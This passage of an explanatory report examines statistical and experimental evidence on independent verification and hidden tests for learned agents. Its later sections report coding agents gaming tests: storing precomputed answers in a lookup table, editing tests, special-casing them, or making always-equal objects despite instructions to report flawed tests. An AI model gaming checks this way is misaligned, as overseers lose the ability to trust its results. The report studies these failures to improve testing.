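A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for this luck of the draw. If a team repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, the usual approximation is

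$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1 - \hat p)}{n}}$$

Imrie and colleagues give no intervals. The calculations from here on are not theirs, but apply standard formulas to their published figures.

| Test | Arrivals, 95% interval | Collisions, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, 1,000 random starts | 57.2% to 63.2% | 5.9% to 9.2% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 56.5% to 65.1% | 3.4% to 7.4% |
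| Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | 51.5% to 63.7% | 4.3% to 10.9% |

All three intervals for arrivals include 60%, so the internal test did not show that the vehicle meets the first requirement, and the targeted test did not show that it fails. The vehicle arrived 144 times in the targeted test, six fewer than required, and that shortfall could easily be due to chance. There is also no good evidence that starting near the obstacle makes arrival less likely. The gap in arrival rates between the verifiers' random and targeted trials is 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 11.

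More trials would have done little to support the internal pass. If the measured rate had stayed at 60.2%, the developers would have needed about 230,000 trials to raise the bottom of the interval to 60%. With a measured rate of 65%, about 350 trials would be enough. A team that wants to demonstrate a requirement in a practical number of trials has to build an agent that exceeds it by a clear margin.

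The evidence on collisions is better. In both random tests, the whole interval is below 10%, so the vehicle probably meets the third requirement in ordinary conditions. The published figure of 7.56% can't be exact, because 1,000 missions can't produce 75.6 collisions, but either 75 or 76 would lead to the same conclusion. Near the obstacle, the interval extends to 10.9%, so the pass that Imrie and colleagues report there is no more certain than the failure on arrivals.

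### Time in the unsafe zones

The clearest finding concerns the unsafe zones, though it depends on how one reads the second requirement. That requirement limits each mission to 20 timesteps in these zones, while both teams reported an average over all missions. The average in the targeted test was 23.48, so at least one mission must have exceeded the limit. On a strict reading, the vehicle therefore failed the requirement in that test, and no confidence interval is needed to establish this.

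An average below 20 timesteps does not show that most missions stayed within the limit. The developers' average of 15.94 would be the same if, of their 1,000 missions, 759 had spent 21 timesteps in unsafe zones, one had spent a single timestep there, and 240 had avoided them. More than three-quarters of missions would then have broken the limit in a test that the developers recorded as a pass. Real results are unlikely to look like this, but the developers could have ruled it out by counting the missions that went over 20, since their training plan already included recording the time spent in unsafe zones for each trial.

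Averages are common in this field. Ji and colleagues, for example, score training methods by average cost. On their task that resembles the York team's, four of eight methods designed to respect a cost limit kept the simulated car's average cost within it. An average is sensible for comparing training methods and for measuring harm that accumulates across many missions, such as wear on a fleet, but not for goods that one long exposure can ruin.

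If the project had meant to limit the average, the evidence of a failure would be weaker. The published results omit the standard deviation, which measures how much the missions varied. If it were above roughly 28 timesteps, the interval around 23.48 would extend down to 20. That is possible when many vehicles run out of energy, because a few stuck inside a zone for 200 timesteps would widen the spread. The comparison with random starts is more robust. If both groups varied equally, their standard deviation would have to exceed about 52 timesteps before chance could plausibly explain the gap between 15.51 and 23.48.

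### Why random trials missed it

Vehicles seldom start so close to the obstacle when positions are random. On a square floor 3 units wide, the ring between 0.2 and 0.3 units from the obstacle covers

$$\frac{\pi\,(0.3^2 - 0.2^2)}{3^2} \approx 1.7\%$$

of the area. About 17 of the developers' 1,000 test missions would have begun there, and 8 or 9 of their 500 training trials. Even if the vehicle had spent 8 extra timesteps in unsafe zones on each of those 17 missions, the overall average would have risen by only 0.14.

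There may have been no such starts. Simulators often keep objects apart when they lay out a floor. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, the earlier simulator that Ji and colleagues built on, the layout code in *engine.py* reserves a radius of 0.4 around the robot and 0.15 around a vase by default. It rejects any layout in which the two overlap, so the robot never starts within 0.55 of a vase. The newer simulator has its own settings, which the York researchers may have changed, and they state that an object can occupy any free position. But if a similar default applied, 1,000,000 random trials would be no better than 1,000 at revealing what happens when the robot starts 0.25 metres from a vase. The developers would have to read the layout code or plot the starting positions to discover the gap.

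Random trials also provided some testing near the obstacle, because a vehicle can drive close to it in the middle of a mission. In those cases, however, the vehicle had chosen its own approach and speed, whereas the verifiers placed it in a position it might have learned to avoid.

Whether the weakness matters depends partly on how often vehicles start beside obstacles in actual use. In a warehouse where staff load the vehicles next to the shelves, this could happen on most missions.

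### The second team's contribution

The verifiers exposed the weakness by choosing where the vehicle started. The developers could have done the same, because Imrie and colleagues allow an internal test plan to include targeted tests. A developer who wanted to check the limit on collisions might well have started a few hundred trials beside the obstacle. The developers ran only random trials, so the case compares random with targeted testing at least as much as it compares developers with verifiers.

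The results show no benefit from hiding the verification plan, which is meant to stop developers from training for particular tests. The vehicle arrived in 60.2% of the developers' trials and 60.8% of the verifiers' trials, which used fresh random layouts. If the developers had fitted it to their own trials, it should have done worse in the verifiers'. But the developers' trials also used fresh random layouts, which left little to memorise, and the developers tested only one version, so they could not have selected a lucky one. Hiding the plan would have been more useful if they had trained fifty vehicles and kept the one with the best score on a fixed set of layouts.

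The example also lacks a comparison group. To measure what the second team added, researchers would need to give other developers the same 750 extra trials to use as they wished, and repeat the exercise with many trained vehicles. Imrie and colleagues wrote both teams' plans into a single running example to illustrate a procedure, not to run such an experiment. They intend to scale the example up with a physical robot that learns in simulation before it drives in the real world. That project could include a group of developers whose only extra instruction is to look for starting positions where the robot fails.

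## The theory of hidden tests and separate authors

The York developers had one trained vehicle to test. Developers more often train many versions of an agent and keep the best, so even careful, honest developers have a reason to want a second test. Two further reasons are that developers learn something from each result of a hidden test and that two groups of people often overlook the same weakness. Statisticians and reliability engineers worked out most of the mathematics for other purposes, such as machine-learning competitions and backup software for aircraft.

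### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose that a safety requirement calls for a success rate of at least 60%, and that developers have trained 20 versions of an agent, each with a true rate of 58%. They test every version on 1,000 random trials. The standard deviation of a measured rate, which is the typical size of the error due to luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{1000}} \approx 0.0156$$

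or about 1.6 percentage points. A version has to be 2 points lucky to pass, and the chance of that is about 11%. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.106)^{20} \approx 0.89$$

The developers will therefore probably find a version that appears to meet the requirement, although no version actually does. The best of the 20 scores about 60.9% on average, so the developers overrate it by nearly 3 points.

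New random trials remove this bias, because the luck that made a version win does not carry over to them. If a verification team gives the winner 500 new trials and requires at least 300 successes, the winner passes about 19% of the time. If it fails, the developers can send another 58% version, and the verifiers can run another 500 new trials. The chance that at least one of five such versions passes is

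$$1 - (1 - 0.195)^{5} \approx 0.66$$

The verifiers could allow for this by raising the pass mark. If they set it at 316 successes in 500 trials (63.2%), the chance that a 58% version passes at least once in five attempts would fall to about 5%. But an agent with a true rate of 63%, which comfortably meets the requirement, would then fail about half of its tests, a trade-off that larger tests avoid.

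Selection does less harm when the versions' true rates differ. Suppose these rates follow a bell curve around 58% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score among the 20 will then be about 64.3% on average, and the version with that score will have a true rate of about 63%. The developers have overrated it by about 1.3 points, but they have found an agent that is better than average.

Fresh trials work equally well whoever runs them. Developers with a fast simulator could give each of the 20 versions 10,000 trials instead of 1,000, and the chance that any of the 58% versions passed would drop to about one in 2,000. They could also retest the winner themselves on fresh trials. But somebody has to count the attempts, because a pass on 500 fresh trials is much weaker evidence if four earlier versions failed the same kind of test and nobody reports those failures.

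### What each result gives away

When an agent fails a hidden test, its developers resume training with some knowledge of the test. If the verifiers then reuse the same trials, each new version depends on earlier results, which creates a problem in addition to luck. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

Without adaptation, the price of testing many versions is modest. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on the chance that any of $k$ measured rates is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, when the developers fix all $k$ versions before they see a result and test each on the same $n$ trials:

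$$P(\text{some error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 4.3 percentage points for one version, 5.8 for 20 and 7.3 for 1,000. The formula no longer applies once the developers use one version's result to design the next.

Blum and Hardt studied competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where participants submit answers for a set of test examples and receive a score. The correct answers stay hidden. They describe an attack on such a competition, which resembles cheating on a long yes-or-no exam:

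1. Submit many answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these slight advantages. The false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of sheets and $n$ the number of questions. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 sheets, a rough calculation gives a final score of about 61%, but the cheat would still score 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 scored answers and 8,000 unscored ones, and found a strongly inflated score on the scored answers and chance performance on the rest.

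Developers can get similarly misleading results without trying to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who wants to predict a label from 10,000 attributes. The analyst has 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 set aside for testing, called holdout data. All the labels and attributes are random, so no method can do better than 50%. The analyst keeps attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, combines the 500 strongest, and tests the result on the holdout data. The measured accuracy is over 63%, which is misleading because the analyst had already used the holdout data to choose the attributes.

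### Ways to ration the feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most scores. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the margin is one percentage point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many thousands of answers the participant submits. The random sheets in the attack mostly fail to beat the previous best, so the cheat learns almost nothing from them. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the error of the Ladder is at most of the order of

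$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

while the error of an ordinary scoreboard can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. These expressions leave out constant factors, so they describe how fast the error grows and not how large it is in a given competition.

The protection weakens if one participant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the amount of test data needed under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Verifiers would face the same problem if several teams in one company submitted agents separately and shared the results.

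Dwork and colleagues propose a different gatekeeper, a program called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to the training data but can query the holdout data only through the program. For each query, Thresholdout compares the answers from the two datasets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could already compute. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

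The noise limits how much any single holdout example can influence the answer, a property called differential privacy. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They ran both simulations with settings lower than their proof requires, so the proof does not guarantee this success.

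A verification team could imitate Thresholdout by telling developers only whether the two teams' results roughly agree. This would suit general tests, in which both teams draw trials from the same operating domain. It would suit targeted tests less well, because verifiers choose conditions in which they expect the agent to do worse than in the internal tests. The results would often disagree, which would quickly use up the budget.

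Both remedies limit how much information their answers give. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the group behind Thresholdout, showed how to answer arbitrary questions with an amount of data that grows as the square root of the number of questions. Hardt, Steinke and Ullman proved in two other papers that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can do much better. The Ladder avoids this limit because it tracks only the best score so far.

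### Counting what the developers have learned

Dwork and colleagues also give a bound that covers any kind of feedback. Suppose that a hidden test would wrongly approve an unsafe agent with a probability of at most $\beta$ if the developers had heard nothing about it. Now suppose that they have received $k$ bits of feedback, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They could have received at most $2^k$ different messages, and built at most $2^k$ different agents in response. The probability that the test wrongly approves the agent they did build is therefore at most

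$$2^k \beta$$

If $\beta$ is one in a million, ten pass-or-fail verdicts raise the limit to about one in a thousand. A report that identifies the one condition out of 1,000 in which the agent failed contains about ten bits. Two such reports raise the limit above 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. The real risk may still be small, since the bound allows for developers who exploit every bit in the worst possible way.

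When failures are rare, the developers learn less than this suggests. If an agent faces up to 100 checks and the verifiers stop after two failures, there are only about 5,000 sequences of verdicts the developers could have received before the last check. With $\beta$ at one in a million, the limit is about 0.5%. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a method called SparseValidate. It allows many questions but few failures, because the developers learn very little from a long run of expected passes.

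Hawkins and colleagues leave this channel open in AMLAS because developers need some explanation of a failed verification to repair the model. Given the bound, verifiers have reason to record what they disclose in each round and to replace part of the test once they have disclosed a lot.

### Why reuse has often done little harm

Blum and Hardt also examined a real Kaggle competition, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. Kaggle computed the public scores from 3,600 test examples and the final ranking from another 8,400. If the teams had fitted their programs to the public examples, their public scores should have been better than their final ones. After 1,785 submissions, the 50 leading entries did slightly worse on the public examples than on the final ones, probably because the public photographs happened to be harder.

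Larger studies later found similar results. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting from test reuse. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs to match a test that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but programs that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones. The researchers attributed the fall to slightly harder photographs rather than to reuse.

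Blum and Hardt suggest that participants who check only whether their latest program clearly beats their previous best behave as if the Ladder were already in place, because they ignore the small fluctuations that the attack exploits. This explanation is reassuring about ordinary habits, but those habits offer no protection against an automated search that uses every small change in the score. These studies also concern programs that label fixed examples, and a learned agent's developers may get much more detailed feedback than a single score.

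### What a simulator leaves to hide

Developers and verifiers of photograph classifiers have a limited number of photographs, whereas a simulator can produce a new layout for every trial. Verifiers who use a simulator never need to repeat a trial, so developers cannot fit an agent to particular trials. The verifiers mainly need to hide which conditions and measures they chose, such as starting a vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle or counting its time in unsafe zones.

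Suppose that an agent may meet 100 difficult conditions and fails in 20 of them. The verifiers choose ten at random, find two failures and report them. The developers repair both without affecting the other conditions. If the verifiers test the same ten conditions again, the agent passes everything, even with new random layouts, although it still fails in 18 of the other 90. If they choose ten new conditions instead, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 91%:

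$$1 - \frac{72}{90} \times \frac{71}{89} \times \cdots \times \frac{63}{81} \approx 0.91$$

Telling the developers about the two failures helped, because the agent now handles two more conditions. Test results from the ten original conditions still show how the agent behaves in those ten, but they no longer indicate how it behaves in the rest.

Trials are hard to produce for some learned agents. Physical robots take time to run and can break. For a language model that repairs software, somebody may have to write each task and a way to check the result. A team with 200 such tasks is in nearly the same position as the organiser of a Kaggle competition, and has more reason to ration its feedback.

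### Weaknesses that both teams miss

New trials and secrecy do not help if the verifiers never think of the condition in which the agent fails. A second team may think of it when the first did not, but the benefit is usually smaller than multiplying the two teams' probabilities of missing it would suggest.

The mathematics comes from research on redundant software. For systems such as flight controls, engineers have sometimes had several teams write the same program separately, so that the system can run all the versions and take a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that these versions will generally fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. In one of their invented examples, a vote among five versions fails about 100 times less often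 than a single version. If the failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often.

Fifteen years later, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to people who look for faults in one program. Let $\theta(i)$ be the probability that a team using a given method misses fault $i$. If two teams use that method and do not communicate, the probability that both miss fault $i$ is $\theta(i)^2$. For a fault picked at random, the probability is the average of these squares:

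$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is what independence would give. The second is the variance, which measures how much faults differ in how hard they are to find. It is zero only if all the faults are equally hard to find, which Littlewood and colleagues consider practically impossible.

Suppose that half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and that a team misses each easy fault with probability 0.1 and each hard fault with probability 0.7. On average it misses 40% of faults. If two such teams missed faults independently, both would miss a given fault 16% of the time, but the variance of 0.09 in the miss probability across faults raises this to 25%. When the first team has missed a fault, the fault is probably a hard one, so the second team misses it with probability 0.625 instead of 0.4.

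Different methods can reverse the effect. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's work in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that develop programs in deliberately different ways, and showed that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. For two methods of finding faults, A and B, Littlewood and colleagues give

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

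The covariance is positive if the same faults are hard for both methods, and negative if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. The table compares a second team that uses the first team's method with one that has the opposite strengths.

| Faults | First team misses | Second team, same method | Both miss | Second team, opposite strengths | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
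| Easy half | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Hard half | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.07 |

Each second team misses 40% of faults when it works alone, so comparing their individual records would show no difference. Yet choosing the one whose strengths are opposite to the first team's reduces the share of faults that both teams miss from 25% to 7%. Littlewood and colleagues think this kind of negative covariance is more realistic to hope for between methods of finding faults than between different ways of writing a program. Combining random trials with trials that start beside obstacles may be an example.

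The number of faults a team finds can also be misleading. Suppose an agent has ten faults, nine of which each cause a failure in one trial in 100,000, while the tenth causes one in 1,000. Finding only the nine would prevent about 8% of failures, while finding only the tenth would prevent about 92%. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same equations hold for reliability if each fault counts in proportion to the failures it causes.

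These equations fit learned agents imperfectly. Littlewood and colleagues treat faults as separate items, and in the reliability calculations they assume that engineers always remove a fault they find, but retraining an agent may not remove it.

### What the mathematics does not settle

Calculating the size of the effects from these equations requires the number of versions that developers compare, the feedback that verifiers provide, and how hard each fault is for each team to find. Few projects record the first two, and nobody can list the faults that both teams missed unless a researcher planted them.

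Studies of redundant programs give some idea of how much failures can overlap. Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted the assumption that programs written separately by people fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats their analysis on 48 programs written by AI coding agents, in different combinations of model, supporting software and programming language. It counts 429 coincident failures in a million test cases, where independence would predict about 115. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) tests programs generated by 14 language models and finds that pairing them can improve reliability. The improvement depends on the task, the programming language and the way the models generate the code. The paper also reports that a later experiment with human programmers had far fewer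 coincident failures, after training improved and specifications became more stable.

All of these figures describe programs that fail on the same input, and test teams may overlook the same weakness in an agent more or less often than that. Still, the results are a reason for caution when developers and verifiers both ask language models to suggest tests. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on hardware design, Wang (2026) warns that different AI agents may share training data or a mistaken specification, so their agreement adds less confidence than it seems to.

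The mathematics also does not settle how much verifiers should know about the developers' work. Reading the internal test plan would lower the covariance if it led the verifiers to look where the developers did not, and raise it if they absorbed the developers' blind spots. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

The equations also don't require a separate team for every benefit. Developers can rerun a winning version on fresh trials, and a program can ration feedback. One team using two very different methods could find more problems than two teams with the same habits would. Wang separates four things that people often combine under the word "independence": separate authority over acceptance, independently written requirements, different verification methods, and protected holdout tests. A project could adopt any of them without the others.

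The equations leave out incentives. A developer under pressure to release an agent may be tempted to look at the hidden results once more, or to weaken a test that the agent keeps failing. Even without such pressure, developers cannot hide a plan from themselves, so a hidden verification plan needs at least one other person. The theory does not show whether that person has to work for another team, department or company.

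## Experiments on who writes the tests

Nearly all the controlled experiments on who writes the tests concern ordinary programs. In the recent ones, a language model writes the program in place of the developers, and the researchers test that program, not the model. The results are therefore indirect evidence about testing learned agents. But the researchers knew which faults were present, so they could count how many each author's tests detected.

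### A coding agent and a fresh verifier

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, build three small services from written specifications. One service stores documents and takes payments, one books rooms, and one lends out equipment. The agent, which they call the builder, also received a few visible tests of normal use. It wrote each program along with its own tests, and had up to five rounds to correct them.

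A second copy of the same model then acted as the verifier. It started in a fresh context, with none of the builder's conversation or tests. In the first phase, it wrote tests from the specification alone. In the second phase, it could also read the builder's program. It then received up to six altered copies of that program which its tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them.

To score the tests, Sion and April used 46 seeded faults, which are errors planted on purpose. Each is a small edit to a correct reference program that the visible tests miss and a hidden set of tests catches. They ran the whole procedure five times per service and recorded the percentage of faults that each author's tests detected:

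| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17 faults) | Equipment loans (15 faults) | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
| Verifier, from the specification only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| Verifier, with the code from the start | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Verifier, both phases | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
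| Another provider's verifier, both phases | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 |

The main comparison, which Sion and April registered before the runs, was between the builder and the two-phase verifier. Eleven faults favoured the verifier, one favoured the builder, and 34 were ties. If the two were equally good, each of the 12 untied faults would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

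$$2 \times \frac{1 + 12}{2^{12}} \approx 0.006$$

The figure is still 0.006 after a correction for the study's two registered comparisons.

This calculation treats the faults as the sample, but the experiment covered only three services. Seven of the eleven faults came from room booking and the other four from documents and payments. On equipment loans, both authors' tests detected the same 14 faults in every run. The verifier was clearly better on some of these services, but this is weak evidence of what would happen on a fourth.

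The builder's tests and the two-phase verifier's tests differed mostly on faults in subtle interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, a payment request can carry a label so that a retry does not charge the customer twice. The specification ties this label to the user, and so did the builder's program in every run. But none of the builder's tests checked this, so they would all still pass if somebody later changed the program to tie the label to a single login session. In ten opportunities to catch this fault or a similar one, the builder's tests caught none and the two-phase verifier's tests caught six.

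Sion and April had revised this service's specification after a pilot to state such interactions precisely, so they knew something about what builders miss. The room-booking service is better evidence in this respect because a model from another company, Mistral, wrote its specification and faults.

### Fresh eyes or more work

In the two-phase condition, the tests written from the specification alone accounted for 213 of the 220 detections. The tests added after reading the code contributed the other seven, which the first phase had missed. The order of the phases partly explains this difference, because the verifier could see its earlier tests and had little reason to repeat them. When each kind of verifier worked alone, the one that read the code detected slightly more faults, so reading the developers' work evidently did not keep it from finding these faults.

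Reading the code may also have kept the verifier from noticing gaps in the specification. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification. The verifier with only the specification asked in four of five runs whether a rule about ignoring capital letters also covered letters beyond the basic Latin alphabet, and in three of five whether a payment label could be empty. The verifier that had the code from the start never raised either point, perhaps because the code already implemented an answer to each. This is a reason for verifiers to write some tests before looking at the developers' work, even if they look at it later.

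The comparison between builder and verifier has a gap that Sion and April do not discuss. Each verifier used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. The builder got no extra tokens to write more tests, and never saw the altered programs its tests had missed. The verifier may have done better because it was fresh, because it did more work, or both. A builder given the same extra tokens and the same altered programs would have been the natural control.

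The study also did not measure the effect of hiding tests from the builder, so its result concerns only who writes them. In every verifier condition, the builder learned which guarantee it had violated and on what input, but never saw the test code.

The other provider's verifier, GPT-5.5, did no better than the builder on average. The verifier that used the builder's own model did better than GPT-5.5 on thirteen faults and worse on none. Sion and April point out that comparing one pair of models cannot separate the effect of the provider from that of the model's ability. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens, against 126,000 for the other two-phase verifier. Although its average equalled the builder's, GPT-5.5 did better on room booking and worse on documents and payments, so the two did not miss all the same faults.

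All the builder's finished programs passed the hidden tests, so the verifier never had a faulty release to stop. Planted faults are a reasonable substitute, but they may be easier or harder to detect than a coding agent's own mistakes.

### False alarms

Independent tests can also be wrong. Sion and April considered a simple release rule that blocks a program if it fails any test. Under this rule, the two-phase verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of 15 programs, even though every program was correct.

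Most of these alarms came from a defect in the harness, the software that ran the tests. The harness called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the reference. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They had left invalid tests out of the detection scores, so the defect did not create the verifier's advantage. When they ran the affected tests properly, the split between verifier and builder went from 11–1 to 11–0.

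Even with the harness repaired, the two-phase verifier's tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 programs, although only 0.7% of its tests were genuinely wrong. Small error rates add up when a program must pass everything. With 100 independent tests, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.993^{100} \approx 0.50$$

If the release rule ignores tests that the reference program fails, the number of blocked programs falls to two. Both programs failed tests that required the service to accept passwords made of characters it could not encode. The specification leaves open whether it must accept them. But a real project does not normally have a correct reference program for screening tests, so somebody has to examine each failure.

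The builder could reject a reported failure that contradicted the specification, and no false alarm led it to break a correct program. In one run, it found that the harness was calling the tests without their arguments and left its program unchanged. A less careful builder might have broken the program to make the tests pass.

Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, describe how their company sorts failures before anyone changes the code. A failure may come from a bug, a missing requirement, an ambiguous requirement, or noise such as a broken test environment, and only a bug requires repairing the program. Wang adds that correcting a faulty test changes the specification and needs separate review, since an agent could otherwise adjust its own test until the program passes.

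Tests written by a separate author can also miss errors. In the company's payments feature, one agent wrote the program and another wrote tests without seeing the code. The program passed, but it later failed to deduct deposits customers paid outside the payment system, and it applied discounts incorrectly. Both agents had worked from a specification that omitted the rules for these deposits and discounts.

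### Programs fitted to visible tests

Sion and April's builder did not fit its programs to the visible tests. On larger tasks, other coding agents have. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. For each task the agent received a specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The researchers then ran held-out tests, which the agent never saw and which combine the same features. They measured the gap between the two pass rates:

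$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests in most settings. Yet Claude Code, a coding tool running the model Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although the relationship was loose ($R^2 = 0.21$).

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the best visible score,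 so it selected the table. Developers can make the same error when they choose among many trained versions by a test score.

Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but failed when combined. The gap could therefore have arisen because the held-out tests were hidden or because they were harder. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these causes by adding combined tests to the visible set. On a database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so most of it had come from omissions in the visible tests that the developers could have fixed themselves. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

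They also tested a compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It had passed every program in the standard collection of more than 900 tests that its developers used. It then passed 97.8% of the visible tests in SpecBench and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the gap came from faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three inputs to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks only that valid programs run correctly. Somebody had to think of trying faulty programs to expose this weakness, and keeping the tests secret made no difference.

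Longer optimisation against a visible score can make the problem worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. They could see how fast each piece ran separately, but the real aim was to speed up the training of whole neural networks. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps. The team also had agents review their own work for signs that they were exploiting the score. This reduced the problem in some settings but increased it in others, so it could not replace a separate check.

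### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) directly compares visible and hidden tests. The researchers took existing programming tasks and altered their tests to contradict the specification. For example, a test might require a function for recognising prime numbers to reject 7. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and report flawed tests, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions.

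GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects when the researchers had changed one expected answer in the tests. It passed 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short, self-contained puzzles with one expected answer changed, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or created an object that counts as equal to anything.

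When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the agents passed almost none of the altered tasks drawn from software projects. But the agents also did worse on the original, fair tasks, presumably because visible tests help an author understand what the program should do. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, though not from using other tricks. The results support Hawkins and colleagues' worry that developers will work around tests they can see.

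Letting agents stop and flag a task for a person also reduced how often GPT-5 exploited the contradictory tests, from 54% to 9%. On the puzzles, stricter instructions reduced its rate from 92% to 1%. The experiment used deliberately wrong tests and models from 2025, so it measured how willing those models were to exploit a test, not how often today's agents do so when the tests are sound.

ImpossibleBench is also a targeted test of a learned agent. It tests what a coding agent does when its instructions and tests conflict. Such conflicts would seldom arise in ordinary tasks, just as random starts seldom placed the delivery vehicle beside an obstacle.

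### Separate programmers, shared faults

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile.

Each student received 15 worked examples and could write further tests. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. This test could not reliably catch rare failures. A program that fails on one case in a thousand would pass about 82% of the time.

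Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number would have been about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

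About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers when rounding mattered. Others forgot that an angle is 180 degrees when its three points lie on a line with the corner in the middle. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, all the shared faults occurred at both universities, so putting the programmers in separate organisations had not prevented them.

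Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be the most likely to survive testing, because compilers and tests tend to catch random mistakes. If so, a verification team that receives an agent after months of internal testing would mostly face shared faults.

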